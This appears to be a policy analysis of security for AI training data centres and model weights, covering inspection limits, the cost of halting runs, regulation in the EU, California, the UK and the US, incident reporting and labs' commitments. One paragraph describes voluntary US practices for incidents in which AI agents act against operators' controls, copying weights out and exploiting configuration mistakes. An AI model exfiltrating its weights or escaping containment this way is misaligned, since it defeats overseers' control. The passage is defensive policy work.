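Ordinary network security inspects data as it enters and leaves a site and at a few checkpoints between internal networks. In a training cluster, most data moves between accelerators exchanging gradients. If 100,000 accelerators each have a link of 400 gigabits per second, the internal network can carry up to 40,000 terabits per second. Inspecting all of that traffic would require 40,000 firewalls that each handle one terabit per second, and each would add delay. Most of this data also bypasses the servers' own software, because the network cards write it directly into another machine's memory.

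A standard that only requires the operator to inspect internal traffic is therefore close to useless here, though the operator can still monitor the slower parts of the site. FAI recommends treating the baseboard management controller network as one of the most sensitive systems and protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as administrator accounts. An egress limit also works without inspecting internal traffic.

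#### Stopping a run to contain an intruder

Standard advice after a break-in is to disconnect the affected machines quickly, but in a synchronised training run, doing so can stop all the others. At $3 per accelerator per hour, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $7.2 million a day. Security staff may have to decide at night, based on one ambiguous alarm, whether to disconnect machines.

If a theft would cost the company $720 million and a day's stop would certainly prevent it, stopping pays only when the chance of a real theft is above 1%. A company can agree in advance on this kind of threshold and on who may order the stop, so that nobody has to argue about it during an attack.

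Restarting is difficult too. FAI finds that existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough, either as a means of recovery or as copies of the model. An intruder with three weeks of access may have altered every checkpoint saved in that time, and going back to the last trusted one would lose three weeks of computing.

FAI suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an "overlay", a document that adapts each control to AI training. The SL5 draft takes a similar approach. NIST is also developing overlays for securing AI systems, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Adapting NIST's controls seems better than starting again, because auditors and suppliers already know them.

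### What the law requires in December 2026

The think tank New America observed that governments have mostly treated AI data centres like any others and set no separate cybersecurity requirements for them. Binding rules therefore apply to AI sites indirectly, through requirements on the developer, the cloud service, the chips or the customer.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main security duties | Who checks |
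|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately; report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the security duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a plan that includes securing unreleased weights; report certain incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
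| UK network security regulations of 2018 | Cloud companies, except small ones | Manage security risks; report serious disruptions within 72 hours | The UK's data protection regulator |
| US export licences for AI chips | Companies that export controlled chips, and the foreign sites that receive them | Meet the security and reporting conditions in the licence | The US Commerce Department |
| US defence contracts | Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information | Apply NIST's controls for such information; report cyber incidents within 72 hours | The Pentagon and accredited outside assessors |

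#### The European Union

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it since 2 August 2026. "Adequate" protection is a vague standard, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers who don't sign must show their compliance in some other way.

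The code requires a developer to state which attackers its security should stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders. The developer must then encrypt stored weights, restrict who can reach them, vet staff and test its defences. A draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets developers define the goal. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are public, since a thief would gain little from it.

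A developer that rents servers still has the duty to protect the infrastructure, so it has to write the necessary security into its contract with the cloud company. A separate EU directive, NIS2, covers cloud companies and larger commercial data centres directly, and requires them to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

#### California

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer chooses its own security measures, publishes a description of them, and can be penalised for failing to do what it described. No inspector visits the data centre. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than the cost of leaving the cluster in the earlier example idle for three and a half hours, so the law probably influences developers more through the risk of public embarrassment than through fines.

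#### The United Kingdom

The UK classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more government support in an emergency but doesn't oblige them to meet a security standard. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, was meant to add that obligation. As introduced, it covered data centres with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage their security risks, report a significant incident within 24 hours, and answer to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government planned to bring most of these duties into force through further regulations after Parliament passed the Bill.

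#### Chips and defence purchases

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have set detailed security requirements for foreign sites with American chips, but it announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to comply. The department now relies mainly on conditions in individual licences. In November 2025, for example, it approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 in the UAE, provided that G42 met security and reporting requirements. A foreign buyer can also apply for a standing authorisation, which requires it to describe its security and accept visits from US officials.

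These conditions chiefly aim to stop China from getting chips or remote access to them, though guarded buildings and controlled logins also protect weights. Oddly, a data centre in Abu Dhabi may have to meet federal security conditions that wouldn't apply to the same company's site in Texas. Congress is considering more controls on chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to report their location.

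Within the United States, the government can influence security most strongly through its own purchasing. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys and to put them into contracts. These standards would apply to suppliers of military AI, but not to developers that do no military work. A supplier might find it easier to apply one standard to all its sites than to maintain two. Federal agencies' own data centres may have lost some protection. Udinmwen (2026) warned in June, in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*, that the law setting security requirements for these centres was about to lapse with no sign of a replacement.

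### Reporting a break-in

SB 53 requires a company to report the theft or alteration of its weights, normally within 15 days, only if this leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the company could keep the theft secret without breaking SB 53, because the theft would probably injure nobody for a long time. The EU's code is stricter. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the code includes the theft of weights as an example.

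Most AI companies have no general duty to report incidents to the US government, according to IAPS. A 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors to report major incidents within 72 hours, but it depends on a federal rule to define who is covered. IAPS wants that rule to include AI data centres, and also recommends sharing near misses. In return, the government could declassify warnings about the methods foreign hackers are using.

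AI is still not formally designated as critical infrastructure in the United States. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that the industry therefore lacks the protection standards and information-sharing arrangements that come with designation. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that a report in August called for the designation, with CISA as the lead agency. As in the UK, designation would bring government help sooner than enforceable duties.

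In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' controls. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, which President Trump has officially renamed (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Under these practices, operators should find and restrict every channel through which an agent could copy model weights, expect agents to discover and exploit mistakes in the site's configuration, and check that containment works before restarting an agent.

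Notifying the government is one of the ten practices. But the definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, so it would not cover a spy's use of a hijacked agent to steal weights. That theft would count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the gaps in US reporting of those incidents remain.

### Why companies may spend too little

A stolen model can harm people who have no connection with its developer. The thief might use it to attack a hospital, or a rival state might use it to build weapons. IAPS argues that companies are likely to underinvest in security because they don't suffer this harm themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank, calls the result a clear market failure.

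The company in the example would stop a training run for a day only if the chance of a theft were above 1%. If the theft would also cost the rest of society nine times as much as it cost the company, the total loss would be $7.2 billion, and stopping would be worthwhile for society as a whole at any chance above 0.1%. If an alarm had a 0.5% chance of being real, the company would therefore keep training, even though society as a whole would be better off if it stopped.

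Liability could close part of this gap by making the company pay for the harm. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulation shouldn't shield them. Such liability would be hard to apply to stolen weights, because the victim of an attack two years after the theft would have to show which model the attacker used, where it came from, and that better security would have prevented the theft.

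### The case against detailed rules

Companies already have strong reasons to protect their sites. The owner of a leading model loses much of its advantage if a competitor gets a copy. Business customers ask for audits and can leave after a breach. Insurers can raise their prices, as they have in the Gulf. In October, the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advised US data-centre developers on reducing the risk from foreign adversaries at every stage of a project, which suggests that clients want such advice even without a law requiring it.

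These pressures prevent some kinds of harm better than others. Customers notice an outage immediately and care a great deal about their own data, but they lose little if somebody copies the weights, because the service continues as before. Insurers have almost no record of such thefts on which to base a price. IAPS therefore sees a security standard partly as a way to help the market, because companies could prove to customers, investors and insurers that they meet it.

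Detailed rules also go out of date. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, a regulator might reasonably have made error-correcting memory compulsory and considered the problem solved, but GPUThor defeated that protection 13 months later. Thresholds based on computing power become outdated too. If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about an eighth as many. The new model would fall below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

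RAND studied US security compliance schemes and found that competition makes voluntary commitments doubtful, but that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep small companies out of the market. A rule that specifies the kind of attacker a site must withstand, and requires outsiders to test the site, should stay useful longer than a list of required products. It would also spare small companies from defending against states that have no interest in their models. But it would be hard to find enough testers who can imitate a capable state and whom companies trust inside their buildings.

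### What the laboratories have promised

The security commitments that leading developers published in 2025 differ most in which attackers they cover. Google DeepMind linked its recommendations to RAND's security levels, from about SL2 for a model that helps with weapons to SL4 for one that can automate AI research. xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers without state backing. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures have a similar limit and also don't cover the best-placed insiders. OpenAI required security controls for models with "high" dangerous capabilities and promised to halt development of any "critical" model until it had specified strong enough protection. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

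Each company writes its own security standard and mostly decides for itself whether it has met that standard. Google DeepMind warned that security at one company achieves much less if others don't match it. This is a fair point about dangerous abilities, since a thief can target the least secure developer whose models have them, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others to act first.

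The White House tried a common approach in September 2026, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Outside audits would improve on self-assessment if they included attempts to reach the model weights, but a review of company paperwork would add little.

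#### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

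For security, delaying the start of training makes more sense than delaying the model's release. Checkpoints appear soon after training begins, and by the end of the run a thief could steal a nearly finished model before any customer has used it. Rebuilding access controls before 100,000 accelerators are working also costs far less than stopping them halfway through the run to do it.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model is better evidence of commitment to security than a policy document, because it sets the company back against its competitors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic therefore judges its own progress. Outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and they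 could test its conclusion if their access extends to the security of the model weights.

Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary permissions, close forgotten network exits and test alarms, but far too short to build shielded rooms or obtain new chips, so the delay can't bring Anthropic close to SL5. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a much longer slowdown, agreed with China, mainly because aligning a superintelligent AI could take many years.

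In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Auditors and embedded evaluators could check security at every leading developer, including those that would never delay a run voluntarily. How well they could check data centres would depend largely on whether the law gave them a security standard, and NIST's draft is not yet specific enough to serve as one.
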